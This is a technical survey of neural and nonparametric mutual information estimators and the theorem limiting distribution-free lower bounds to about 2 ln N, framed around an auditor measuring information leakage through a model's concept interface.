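The earlier derivation of this bound relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first proof without it. Dividing the weights for each x by their batch mean makes them average exactly 1 for any critic. The variance is low because there is no separate mean over shuffled pairs to estimate.

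But InfoNCE has a ceiling. The sum in the denominator includes the numerator as one of its terms, and the other terms are positive, so the sum is at least as large as the numerator. The fraction is therefore at most K, and

InfoNCE ≤ log K

The estimate cannot exceed log K, which it approaches when the critic picks the right partner out of K candidates every time. With K = 64, the ceiling is 4.16 nats, or 6 bits, whether 7 or 7,000 bits cross the interface. An estimate of 500 bits would take a batch of at least 2⁵⁰⁰ pairs. Each batch needs K² scores, so the computation grows steeply long before K reaches that size.

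Poole and colleagues also constructed a range of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE, with one adjustable parameter that trades NWJ's variance against InfoNCE's ceiling.

### Why the variance grows exponentially

Suppose there are 22,026 equally likely inputs and T identifies the input, so that I(X;T) = log 22,026 = 10 nats (14.4 bits). A perfect critic gives a matching pair a weight of 22,026 and any other pair a weight of zero. A shuffled pair matches with probability 1/22,026, so the mean weight over shuffled pairs is 1. All of that mean comes from the rare matches.

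A batch of 64 shuffled pairs contains a match only about 0.3% of the time. Without a match, the mean weight is zero and the DV estimate is infinite. NWJ's best critic gives true pairs a score of 11 nats, so the estimate is 11 for a batch without a match and about −333 for a batch with one. These estimates average 10, but an auditor who ran a single batch would almost certainly get 11.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the problem is general. Write r for the perfect weight, p(x,t)/[p(x)p(t)], whose mean over shuffled pairs is 1. Its variance over shuffled pairs is the mean of r² minus 1. Weighting shuffled pairs by r turns them into true pairs, so the mean of r² over shuffled pairs equals the mean of r over true pairs. That mean is at least e raised to the mean of log r, which is e^I. For n independent shuffled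 pairs, this gives

n × variance of the mean weight ≥ e^I − 1

The NWJ estimate has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n at any sample size n. For DV, which takes a logarithm, n times the variance approaches a limit of at least e^I − 1 as n grows.

At 10 nats, e^I − 1 is about 22,025, so a standard deviation of 0.1 nats (a variance of 0.01) requires about 2.2 million shuffled pairs. At 20 nats, it requires about 49 billion.

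The theorem assumes a perfect critic. A weaker critic can give an estimate with less variance, but only with a looser bound. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are independent. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding*, Fritschek, Schaefer and Wunder (2020) matched every x in a batch of 64 with every t except its own, which gave 4,032 shuffled pairs instead of 64. Many of these pairs share an x or a t, so they aren't independent, and the formula doesn't directly give the variance of their mean.

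For DV, the result also holds only in the limit of many samples. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), which audits a DV critic applied to a protein language model, argues that the theoretical bound can't support any claim about variance at the audit's sample size. It instead measures how much the estimate changes with training, across repeated runs, and with the re-pairing method. An auditor could do the same, although agreement between runs doesn't rule out a shared bias.

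Song and Ermon's experiments show both kinds of failure. They used 20-dimensional Gaussian variables with known mutual information and batches of 64. The variance of NWJ rose from 0.06 at 2 nats to 16.5 at 8 nats. InfoNCE had almost no variance at 10 nats, but its estimate was 5.9 nats too low, as expected from its ceiling of 4.16 nats.

### Clipping the weights

Song and Ermon proposed limiting the variance by clipping. Their estimator, SMILE, trains the critic as an ordinary classifier to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. It then uses the DV formula, but clips the weights of the shuffled pairs to between e^−τ and e^τ before taking their mean, where τ is chosen by the analyst.

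The variance of the clipped mean is at most (e^τ − e^−τ)²/(4n), however large I(X;T) is. Song and Ermon's theorem omits the square, which makes the limit too low. With τ = 1 and a true mutual information of 10 nats, SMILE's average error on the Gaussian data was 0.03 nats and its variance was 0.34. When every value of one variable was cubed, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the average error rose to 2.2 nats.

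SMILE isn't a lower bound, and Song and Ermon put quotation marks around "lower-bound" when they spell out its name. The proof of the DV bound requires subtracting the logarithm of the true mean weight, and clipping changes that mean. In the example with 22,026 inputs, with a perfect critic, unlimited samples and τ = 5, clipping lowers the rare weight of 22,026 to 148 and raises the zero weights to 0.0067. The mean weight falls from 1 to about 0.0135, and the estimate becomes 10 + 4.3 = 14.3 nats, which is more than the entropy of the input.

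Fritschek and colleagues point out that clipping can also push the estimate below the true value, and they consider the choice of τ an open problem. Wunder, Groß and colleagues add in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) that SMILE remains unstable in general because it clips only the scores of the shuffled pairs. Both groups propose alternatives that preserve the lower bound. Fritschek and colleagues' guarantee requires a known limit on how much the weights vary, measured by the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of their mean. For a perfect critic this ratio is at least e^I, so the limit must grow exponentially with the mutual information I.

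### How an estimate can exceed the true value

Suppose X and T are unrelated and an auditor has recorded 1,000 pairs. A large enough critic can memorise them, scoring the recorded pairs high and all others low. If the auditor computes InfoNCE on the same 1,000 pairs with K = 1,000, the result is close to log 1,000, or about 10 bits, the same false value that the table of observed frequencies gave. The DV estimate can be even further off, because if the shuffled batch contains none of the recorded pairs, the critic can raise the estimate without limit by scoring the memorised pairs higher.

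Testing the critic on pairs it did not train on removes this source of error, but DV has another. DV subtracts the logarithm of a sample mean, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the true mean, so for a fixed critic its estimates are too high on average. An imperfect critic biases them downward. Poole and colleagues therefore conclude that the value MINE reports is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

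InfoNCE and NWJ avoid this bias on fresh pairs, but a single estimate can still be too high, as the 11-nat reading was. To get a high-confidence lower bound, an auditor can fix the critic, restrict its scores to a set range, compute InfoNCE on many fresh batches and put a standard confidence interval around the average. This bound can't exceed log K.

The estimate also depends on when training stops. According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), stopping too early gives too low a value, while stopping too late raises the estimate on the training data as the estimate on test data falls. This happens because training time sets the finest detail the critic can resolve, as bin width does for a binned estimator. At a deterministic interface where I(X;T) is infinite, the critic's estimate should therefore depend on training time much as a binned estimate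 depends on bin width.

One rule is to report the training estimate from the point in training where the test estimate peaks. *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule because it reduces the bias from overfitting in practice. But the reported estimate comes from pairs that the critic has trained on, so an auditor can't present it as a lower bound.

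### Self-consistency tests

For real images, the true mutual information is usually unknown, so Song and Ermon checked whether estimates at least follow three rules that mutual information must obey. They used MNIST digits and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. In each test, one variable was an image and the other was the same image with its lower rows masked.

- **Independence.** With every row masked, the estimate should be zero.
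- **Data processing.** Adding a second copy of the image, paired with a more heavily masked copy, adds no information, so the estimate should stay the same.
- **Additivity.** Adding a second, independent image and its masked version should double the estimate.

They compared three critic-based estimators with one that fits generative models, here variational autoencoders, to the data.

| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
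|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| Generative models | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | passed |

The critic-based estimates came close to doubling only when very few rows were visible, and the ratio fell towards 1 with more rows. Song and Ermon suggest that saturation of the training objective may be one cause. For InfoNCE, the log K ceiling is enough to explain the result, since an estimate already at the ceiling can't double. An estimator stuck at its ceiling also passes the data processing test automatically, so passing that test is weak evidence that InfoNCE is accurate.

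Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, object that these tests can be highly misleading because they don't compare estimates with true values. The tests can't show how large an error is, or how well an estimator works when little information is shared. But if an estimate doesn't double when the information doubles, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

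### Tests on images and text with known answers

Lee and Rhee built image and text data with known mutual information. For the images, they toss a fair coin to choose the digit 0 or 1, then draw two different MNIST images of that digit. The images share at most 1 bit because they have only the digit in common, and at least 1 bit because a classifier can identify the digit from either image without error. Placing ten digits chosen this way side by side in each image gives 10 bits. Flipping the class of the second image with a chosen probability gives values in between. The text version uses a language model's numerical representations of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

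They tested seven estimators on this data and on Gaussian variables, with batches of 64. The table gives the mean squared error, in squared bits, for true values of 2 and 10 bits. DV and MINE use the same formula for the final estimate, but only MINE trains with the moving average. "No clipping" means a critic trained as in SMILE, with the plain DV formula.

| Estimator | Gaussian, 2 | Gaussian, 10 | Images, 2 | Images, 10 | Text, 2 | Text, 10 |
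|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWJ | 0.14 | 8.9 | 0.29 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| DV | 0.12 | about 10 million | 0.18 | 9.5 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| MINE | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| InfoNCE | 0.12 | 18.4 | 0.18 | 16.7 | 0.16 | 17.8 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 4.2 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 0.19 | 9.0 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| SMILE, no clipping | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 4.9 | 0.15 | 2.5 |

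When the true value was 2 bits, every estimator had a typical error of about 0.3 to 0.5 bits. When it was 10 bits, a different estimator did best on each kind of data. InfoNCE's estimates couldn't exceed 6 bits, so they were at least 4 bits too low, a squared error of at least 16. DV was useless on Gaussian data but did fairly well on text, so results on Gaussian data, long the usual test, don't carry over to text.

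Deepening the critic from one layer to five did not help. Image size did not matter either. With 1 bit shared, most estimators were accurate even at 10,000 pixels. But when Lee and Rhee placed the digits over unrelated photographs, accuracy fell sharply once the photographs were strong enough, although the shared information was the same.

Their most relevant result for an audit of interfaces comes from ResNet-50, a trained image classifier. They passed both images of each pair through the network and estimated the mutual information between the two sets of activations at each layer. The data processing inequality implies that lower layers hold at least as much shared information as upper ones. The estimates were smaller in the lower layers, so the critics were missing information there. An auditor who relied on these estimates could wrongly conclude that the lower layers reveal less than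 the upper ones.

This benchmark is also easier than an audit. The shared information is a class label that a simple classifier can identify, but a leak might take any form. Lee and Rhee could pair each image with many others of its class, so they had far more distinct true pairs than their 50,000 samples, whereas an auditor of a deterministic layer gets only one t for each x.

### Normalised scores and the size of the critic's embedding

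Whether 3 nats is a lot depends on how much there was to transmit. Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki (2026), in *NMINE*, therefore divide the estimated information by an estimated entropy. They train three critics with the DV formula. Each compares some of the data with random points spread evenly over the smallest box that contains the samples, which gives an estimate of the divergence D between the two. The first critic handles X and T jointly, the second X alone, and the third T alone. With V as the volume of the box around T, the estimates are

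I(X;T) = D(joint) − D(X) − D(T)

H(T) = log V − D(T)

and the final score is I(X;T)/H(T).

On 5,000 samples of Gaussian data, this score had a smaller average error than a nearest-neighbour method in every setting tested. The error was 0.03 compared with 0.14 in one dimension, and 0.09 compared with 0.17 in eight dimensions. In eight dimensions, the new score was systematically too low, while the nearest-neighbour estimate was too high.

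Eerikinharju and colleagues state that their estimate of I(X;T) is not itself a variational bound. It subtracts two estimates from a third, so even if all three are too low, the result can be too high or too low. The box also depends on the most extreme samples. Because T is continuous, H(T) changes with the units of T. Multiplying a single activation by ten adds 2.3 nats to its entropy, which would cut the score for a standard Gaussian activation by more than half without changing the information. Scores for different layers are therefore comparable only if the auditor first puts all activations on a common scale.

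Gulati and colleagues studied the form of the critic. A joint critic feeds x and t into one network together, so it must run K² times for a batch of K. A separable critic turns x and t into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings, and uses their dot product as the score. It needs only K network runs for each side, which makes large batches practical. But a dot product can only multiply features of x by features of t and add up the results, so it may need long embeddings to express a simple relationship.

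To find out how long the embeddings must be, they generated pairs from a few hidden variables, mapped each side to 500 dimensions, and increased the embedding size until the InfoNCE estimate levelled off. With four hidden Gaussian dimensions, the separable critic needed five embedding dimensions. When the hidden relationship was one-dimensional but split into eight clusters, it needed far more than one. They then replaced the dot product with a small network that takes both embeddings as input. With this hybrid critic, the estimate levelled off at the true number of hidden dimensions in both cases, even after they added noise to the data.

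A separable critic with short embeddings can therefore miss information. An auditor can check for this by increasing the embedding size until the estimate stops rising, though it may also stop because it has reached log K.

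## The proof that a large lower bound cannot be guaranteed

InfoNCE can't report more than log K, and the DV and NWJ estimates become unstable when the mutual information is high. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from samples alone, because N samples from a distribution with enormous mutual information can look just like N samples from one with only about 2 ln N nats.

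### The theorem and its numbers

The theorem covers any procedure B that turns N independent samples of the pair (X,T) into a number. Suppose B is a distribution-free lower bound on I(X;T) that holds with probability at least 0.99. Then, given at least 50 samples from any distribution, the following holds with probability at least 0.96:

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

The true mutual information doesn't appear in this formula. It could be 50 nats or infinite, and B would still almost always be below the limit.

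| Samples N | 2 ln N + 5, in bits |
|---|---|
| 11,788 (the size of the bird dataset) | 34 |
| 1 million | 47 |
| 1 billion | 67 |
| about 10⁷⁴ | 500 |
| about 10¹⁴⁹ | 1,000 |

Doubling the number of samples raises the limit by only 2 bits. A particular method may guarantee much less than the limit.

The theorem rules out proving leakage by subtracting the declared concepts' maximum entropy from a large proven total. In the earlier example, with 112 yes-or-no concepts and a total of 500 bits, an auditor who has only a log of pairs would need about 10⁷⁴ pairs to guarantee the total. The subtraction shows a leak only if the guaranteed total exceeds 112 bits, and even that would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ pairs. The theorem does not rule out proving a leak with a direct lower bound of one or two bits on I(X;T|C).

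### Hiding a small share of p inside q

McAllester and Stratos first prove a limit for the KL divergence D(p‖q). They start from a fact they call the outlier risk lemma. If an event has probability 1/N or less, N independent samples all miss it with probability at least (1 − 1/N)^N. This bound is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows.

Missed events matter for the DV bound because it subtracts the logarithm of the mean of e^f over shuffled pairs. Suppose the critic's scores run from 0 to F. The estimate is highest, at F, when every true pair in the sample scores F and every shuffled pair scores 0. But one in N of all possible shuffled pairs might also score F without any appearing in the sample. The true mean of e^f would then be at least e^F/N, and the true value of the bound at most F − (F − ln N) = ln N. A guaranteed lower bound has to account for this possibility,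 however large F is.

The general proof gives the auditor an advantage. The auditor knows p completely and needs samples only from q. Now mix a small share of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, so the ratio p/q̃ is at most N. Therefore D(p‖q̃) ≤ ln N, even if D(p‖q) is infinite.

We can draw a sample from q̃ by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/N, then drawing from p on heads and from q on tails. By the lemma, N tosses all land tails with probability at least 1/4, in which case the N draws are an ordinary sample from q.

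Let δ be the allowed probability that B is wrong, such as 0.01. Suppose B exceeded ln N on samples from q with probability greater than 4δ. On samples from q̃, it would then exceed ln N with probability greater than ¼ × 4δ = δ. Each of those results would be an error, because D(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. This contradicts the guarantee, so on samples from q, B must be at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

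The online explainer *Why Any Distribution-Free Lower-Bound Estimator for Mutual Information Can’t Beat ln N* gives an intuitive reason for the logarithm. Observing an event of probability 1/N conveys −ln(1/N) = ln N nats, and N samples can easily miss such an event.

In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) restate this theorem for samples from both distributions. Since mutual information is a KL divergence, they conclude that a lower bound on it needs e^I samples. This doesn't follow directly, because for mutual information q must be the product of p's own marginal distributions, and the mixture q̃ generally isn't. The theorem does limit general estimators of KL divergence, such as DV, but it might not apply to a method designed only for mutual information. McAllester and Stratos call the direct application awkward and give another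 proof based on entropy.

### An impostor with fewer values

Let X be discrete with distribution p. Sort its possible values from most to least likely and choose a number k, which will control the probability of failure. Then build an impostor distribution p̃ as follows:

- The kN² most likely values keep their probabilities.
- The next kN² values share all the remaining probability equally.
- All other values get probability zero.

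The impostor has at most 2kN² possible values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). (If p has fewer values than that to begin with, its own entropy is already below the limit and no impostor is needed.)

For example, suppose p is uniform over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values, so its entropy is 1,000 bits, and let N = 1,000 and k = 34. The 34 million values that keep their probabilities have a total probability close to zero. Nearly all of the impostor's probability is spread over the next 34 million values, so its entropy is about 25 bits.

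The two distributions give the common values the same probabilities and differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the rarer values. The counts in a sample can reveal this difference only if a rarer value appears more than once. As in the birthday problem, the chance of a repeat depends on the number of pairs. N samples form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair coincides on a rare value with probability at most 1/(kN²) under either distribution. The chance of any repeat among the rare values is therefore below 1/(2k), or about 1.5% for k = 34.

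Without a repeat, samples from p and p̃ have the same pattern of counts. McAllester and Stratos call this pattern the sample's type. It records how many values occurred once, how many twice, and so on. A procedure that works from the type can't tell which distribution it is dealing with. To be valid for the impostor, its lower bound must usually be at most ln(2kN²), and so it must usually be that low for p as well. The exact result is that

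B ≤ ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k

With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, the limit is 2 ln N + 4.2 nats and the probability is 0.96. The main theorem rounds 4.2 up to 5. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) later improved 1.01/k to 1/k.

A lower bound on entropy also implies a limit on how well any model can predict the data. McAllester and Stratos compare proving such a limit to proving that superintelligence doesn't exist, and they are not surprised that such proofs are unattainable. Data that no current model can predict may still follow a rule that a better model would learn.

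### From entropy to mutual information

For discrete variables, the mutual information I(X;T) never exceeds the entropy H(X). Any valid lower bound on the mutual information is therefore also a valid lower bound on the entropy, so the limit on entropy lower bounds applies to it.

This step fails for continuous variables, whose entropy can be negative. To extend the discrete limit to them, McAllester and Stratos divide the ranges of X and T into cells. The mutual information between the cell numbers never exceeds I(X;T), and it approaches I(X;T) as the cells shrink. Their proof covers distributions whose mutual information is an ordinary integral over densities. They believe the result holds whenever the mutual information is finite, but don't prove it.

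A more serious gap is that the main theorem claims to cover any procedure that takes the samples as input, but the entropy proof covers only procedures that work from the type. This restriction matters little for entropy, because renaming the values of X leaves its entropy unchanged. It matters a great deal at an interface, because critics and decoders use the values of x and t themselves. If no pair occurs twice, the counts are the same whether X and T are closely related or independent. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their version has the same restriction.

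A different impostor closes the gap. It samples at random, with replacement, from a fixed list of N² pairs drawn from the real distribution. Its mutual information is at most ln N² = 2 ln N, since the list has only N² entries. With probability at least one half, N draws from it come from N different entries. They are then N independent pairs from the real distribution, so no procedure can tell them from a real sample, even one that uses every pixel.

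Suppose B exceeded 2 ln N on real samples with probability greater than 2δ. Averaged over all possible lists, it would then exceed 2 ln N on the impostors' samples with probability greater than δ. So for at least one list, B would be wrong more often than its guarantee allows. Therefore B is at most 2 ln N with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 0.98 when δ = 0.01. This result is slightly stronger than the published theorem, and it applies to continuous variables without dividing them into cells.

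An auditor who has logged 1,000 photographs and their logits can't rule out that all the model's photographs come from a fixed list of one million. If they do, no more than 20 bits can cross the interface, however detailed the photographs are.

Later work often gives the limit for mutual information as ln N, as in *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), a paper on choosing experiments, and the title of the online explainer. But ln N is the limit for KL divergence, and also InfoNCE's ceiling when K = N. The theorem's limit for mutual information is about twice as large. The difference hardly helps an auditor who wants to prove 1,000 bits, because that would take 10³⁰¹ samples under the ln N limit and 10¹⁴⁹ under the theorem's, and neither number is obtainable.

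### The error in MINE's theorem

The limit contradicts a theorem that Belghazi and colleagues had published about MINE. They consider a critic with d parameters, whose vector has length at most R, and with scores between −M and M. The number L limits how fast the scores change when the parameters do. Their theorem states that MINE's estimate is within ε of the best value such a critic can achieve, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples n satisfies

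n ≥ 2M² [d ln(16RL√d/ε) + 2dM + ln(2/δ)] / ε²

*Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) uses this formula as stated. For a network with 10,000 parameters, R = 0.1 and L = M = 1, it calculates that 18,756,256 samples give an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. But M = 1 means that all scores lie between −1 and 1, so the DV formula can't give more than 2 nats. To measure 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, M would have to be at least 347. With M = 347 and the other settings unchanged, the sample-size formula gives about 170 trillion samples. If that were right, an auditor could subtract 0.1 from the estimate and have a guaranteed lower bound of nearly 1,000 bits from far fewer than 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

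McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the use of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean, given the range of the values being averaged. The DV formula requires the mean of the scores f, which have a range of 2M, and the mean of e^f, whose values can be as large as e^M (about 22,026 for M = 10). The proof uses the same limit for both. The number of samples n that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of the range, so with the correct range for e^f, n grows exponentially with M.

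A later step in the proof has a related problem. DV takes the logarithm of the mean of e^f, which can magnify an error in that mean by a factor of up to e^M. Belghazi and colleagues allow for this when they prove that MINE converges with unlimited data, but not when they calculate the sample size. Correcting both steps makes n grow roughly as e^(4M).

M must be at least half the mutual information, so a sample size exponential in M is also exponential in the mutual information. This agrees with Song and Ermon's result on the variance of the DV estimate. The August 2021 revision of the MINE paper still contains the faulty step.

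*Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* proposes training the critic on some pairs and computing the bound on others, which saves samples because the error doesn't have to be controlled for every possible critic at once. This split can make a guaranteed bound practical when little information crosses, but it can't raise the bound above the 2 ln N limit.

### What the theorem leaves open

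A lower bound can exceed the limit if it doesn't have to hold for every distribution. Take two vectors of 128 Gaussian variables, in which each variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its partner in the other vector. The mutual information is 106 nats. An auditor who knew that the data had this form, but not the value of the correlation, could determine the mutual information to within about 1 nat from 1,000 samples. Without that knowledge, the theorem limits a guaranteed bound from 1,000 samples to 19 nats. But the guarantee is void if the assumed form is wrong, and samples alone can't confirm the form. Samples drawn from a fixed list of one million pairs of such vectors would pass the same checks at least half the time. It is hard to see how an auditor could justify assuming such a narrow family of distributions for a trained network.

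A weaker assumption is that X and T each have a known, finite number of possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives intervals that hold for every distribution on those values, at any sample size. In one example, T copies a random bit X with 10% errors, and the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's simplest method gives a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a refined method gives 0.516 to 0.551. But if X and T have 1,000 values each, the simplest method needs about 14 billion samples for a margin of 0.34 bits.

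These intervals don't contradict the theorem. If X has at most N² possible values, the mutual information can't exceed 2 ln N. If X has more, the sample could have come from a list of N² pairs, whose mutual information is also at most 2 ln N. An auditor can still use the method to get a lower bound for any data by sorting x and t into a fixed set of cells and computing the interval for the cell numbers. By the data processing inequality, the lower end of that interval is also a valid lower bound on I(X;T).

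An auditor who chooses the inputs knows their distribution as well as having samples. Drawing each input uniformly from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates rules out the impostor, whose inputs all come from a list of N². The decoder bound for inputs of known entropy can therefore exceed the limit.

The theorem also doesn't apply to an auditor who knows the probability formulas for X and T, but that auditor may still need an exponential amount of computing time. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) examines bounds that use a proposal distribution, which is a guess at which inputs could have produced a given t. Making these bounds tight takes a number of draws exponential in the KL divergence between the correct distribution of those inputs and the proposal. If the proposal ignores t and uses the overall distribution of inputs, that divergence averages exactly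 I(X;T), so the auditor gains nothing. A better proposal reduces the computation, and so does the paper's own method, which moves from the proposal to the correct distribution through a chain of intermediate ones.

The theorem also doesn't apply to other measures of dependence. Robertson and Koyejo, who want to evaluate AI-written answers without reference answers, replace KL divergence with total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and lies between 0 and 1. They extend the type-based proof to a wide class of such measures. For total variation, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is hardly a restriction. To get a lower bound, an auditor can take a fixed critic that labels pairs as real or shuffled, add its accuracies on the two kinds of pairs, and subtract 1. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

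A high total variation distance shows that X and T are strongly related but not how many bits cross. If T identifies one of n equally likely inputs, the distance is 1 − 1/n. This is already 0.999 when 10 bits cross and can never exceed 1, so the distance barely differs between 10 bits and 1,000.

The theorem limits only lower bounds. McAllester and Stratos show that samples can give a useful upper bound on entropy through the cross-entropy of a model, but only if the model's log loss has a known maximum. The online explainer wrongly gives the entropy of the observed frequencies plus a small margin as an upper bound. The observed frequencies of 1,000 samples can't have more than 10 bits of entropy, even if the source has 1,000 bits. Upper bounds on mutual information need prior knowledge too. A tiny fraction of the pairs could carry unlimited information without appearing in the sample, so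 no finite upper bound is safe unless something else limits how much information T can hold.

Accepting a lower level of confidence helps very little. By the list argument, a lower bound that may be wrong 10% of the time can exceed 2 ln N at most 20% of the time. No logarithmic limit applies to NWJ's guarantee, which covers only the estimator's expected value, but single estimates can be far from that value.

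The limit also applies to estimators that claim to be accurate rather than to give lower bounds. If an estimator were within 5 nats of the truth 99% of the time for every distribution, subtracting 5 nats from its output would give a valid lower bound, and the theorem would apply. Foresti and colleagues accordingly list the need for a sample size exponential in the mutual information among the fundamental barriers to estimating it. An estimator can still be accurate on particular data without a guarantee for every distribution, and McAllester and Stratos propose their difference-of-entropies estimator on that basis.

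## Nearest-neighbour and density-model estimators

Some estimators approximate the true mutual information without guaranteeing an upper or lower bound on it. They use either the distances between samples or a model of the distribution that produced the samples. On suitable data, a few give correct estimates far above 2 ln N + 5 nats, the most that anyone could guarantee from N samples. They can also be wrong by hundreds of nats, so an auditor needs a reason to think the interface's data resembles data on which the estimator is accurate.

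### Counting neighbours

KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who published it in 2004, is one of the most widely used estimators, and some leakage scores for concept bottleneck models rely on it. It needs no training. The analyst takes N pairs (x, t), picks a small number k, and follows four steps:

1. For each pair, find its k-th nearest neighbour among the other pairs. The distance between two pairs is the gap between their x values or the gap between their t values, whichever is larger. Call the distance to the k-th neighbour ε.
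2. Count the other pairs whose x is closer than ε, regardless of t. Call this number nₓ.
3. Count the other pairs whose t is closer than ε, regardless of x. Call this number nₜ.
4. Average over all N pairs:

I(X;T) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nₜ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number n it equals −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is close to ln n when n is large.

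For example, with k = 3 and 1,000 pairs, one pair might have nine others with a similar x and nine with a similar t. If X and T were independent, we would expect only about 0.1 pairs to match on both. Three do, so this pair contributes ψ(3) + ψ(1,000) − 2ψ(10) = 3.3 nats to the average. If there were 49 matches on each side instead, we would expect about 2.5 joint matches under independence, and the contribution would be close to zero.

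The formula's estimates have an upper limit because the joint neighbours also count towards nₓ and nₜ. With k = 1, the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(2), which is about 11.1 nats for 100,000 samples.

KSG also assumes that the density is roughly even within each neighbourhood. When T nearly determines X, the pairs lie along a thin line or surface, and most of each neighbourhood is empty. Suppose t is x plus noise much smaller than the gap between neighbouring samples. Halving the noise adds one bit to I(X;T), but the neighbours hardly move, so the estimate hardly changes. As McAllester and Stratos note, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan showed in 2015 that KSG needs exponentially many samples, and they proposed more refined nearest-neighbour methods.

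KSG is less accurate on wide layers. Foresti and colleagues tested it on 100,000 samples of Gaussian data with 2 nats of information per dimension. In one dimension it returned the correct 2.00 nats. In eight dimensions it returned 8.9 of 16 nats, and in 64 dimensions only 5.0 of 128, so the estimate fell while the true value rose eightfold.

### Subtracting one entropy from another

A second approach fits probability models to the data. The difference-of-entropies estimator of McAllester and Stratos starts from the identity I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T). They train one model, q(x), to predict x on its own, and another, q(x|t), to predict x from t. Both models learn by minimising cross-entropy. The estimate is the difference between the two average losses:

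I(X;T) ≈ average of [−log q(x)] − average of [−log q(x|t)]

Given unlimited samples, each average is an upper bound on the entropy it replaces, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose H(X) is 100 nats and H(X|T) is 60, so the true mutual information is 40. If the first model's loss is 5 nats too high and the second's is 2 too high, the estimate is 105 − 62 = 43. If the errors are swapped, it is 102 − 65 = 37. An auditor can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, because measuring either error would require the true entropy. The first error disappears only when H(X) is known exactly, as when the auditor chooses the inputs.

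In practice the two errors can be small or nearly cancel. McAllester and Stratos tested the estimator on two vectors of 128 correlated Gaussian variables with 106.3 nats of mutual information. It returned 104.2 nats with Gaussian models, and the same with logistic models, whose shape doesn't match the data. The best critic-based estimator returned 62 nats. But McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to bring its estimate as close as possible to the known answer, which an auditor can't do because the true value is unknown.

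They also tried it on text, using a language model for q(x) and a translation model for q(x|t). The estimates were 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. The true values are unknown. With 68,348 training pairs of articles, no distribution-free method could guarantee more than about 39 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, which should bring the true value close to zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An auditor can run this check on any interface, although it tests the estimator only when the true value is close to zero.

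Another option is to fit three separate models, for X, for T and for the pair, and put them into the definition of mutual information. Foresti and colleagues warn that this can cause large bias, because the joint model implies its own distributions for X and T, which usually disagree with the separate models. If they agree, the error is at most the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the joint model. That divergence is the joint model's cross-entropy minus the true joint entropy, so this bound also depends on an unknown quantity.

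### Flows and diffusion models

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that reshapes complicated data into a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Because it is invertible, it leaves mutual information unchanged. A flow-based estimator trains one flow, f, on the x values and another, g, on the t values. It then treats u = f(x) and v = g(t) as jointly Gaussian and reads the answer from their covariance matrices:

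I(X;T) ≈ ½ log [det Σ(u) × det Σ(v) / det Σ(u,v)]

For a single pair of variables with correlation ρ, this is −½ log(1 − ρ²).

The variables u and v can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, let X be a standard Gaussian variable, and let T be either X or −X, depending on a fair coin toss. T is also standard Gaussian, so neither variable needs reshaping, and their correlation is zero. The formula therefore gives zero nats, but the true mutual information is infinite because T reveals the exact absolute value of X. Some versions train the two flows together or allow richer joint distributions, but the analyst still has to choose a family of distributions simple enough for the calculation, which Foresti and colleagues consider a handicap on real data.

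Diffusion estimators avoid that choice. MINDE, which Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi published in 2024, gradually adds noise to x and trains a network to undo it. The network learns the score, which is the direction in which the probability of the noisy x rises fastest. In the version called MINDE-C, the same network learns the score both with t as an extra input and without it. If t says nothing about x, the two scores agree at every noise level. The estimate adds up their squared differences:

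I(X;T) ≈ ∫ ½ g(s)² × average of ‖score of xₛ given t − score of xₛ‖² ds

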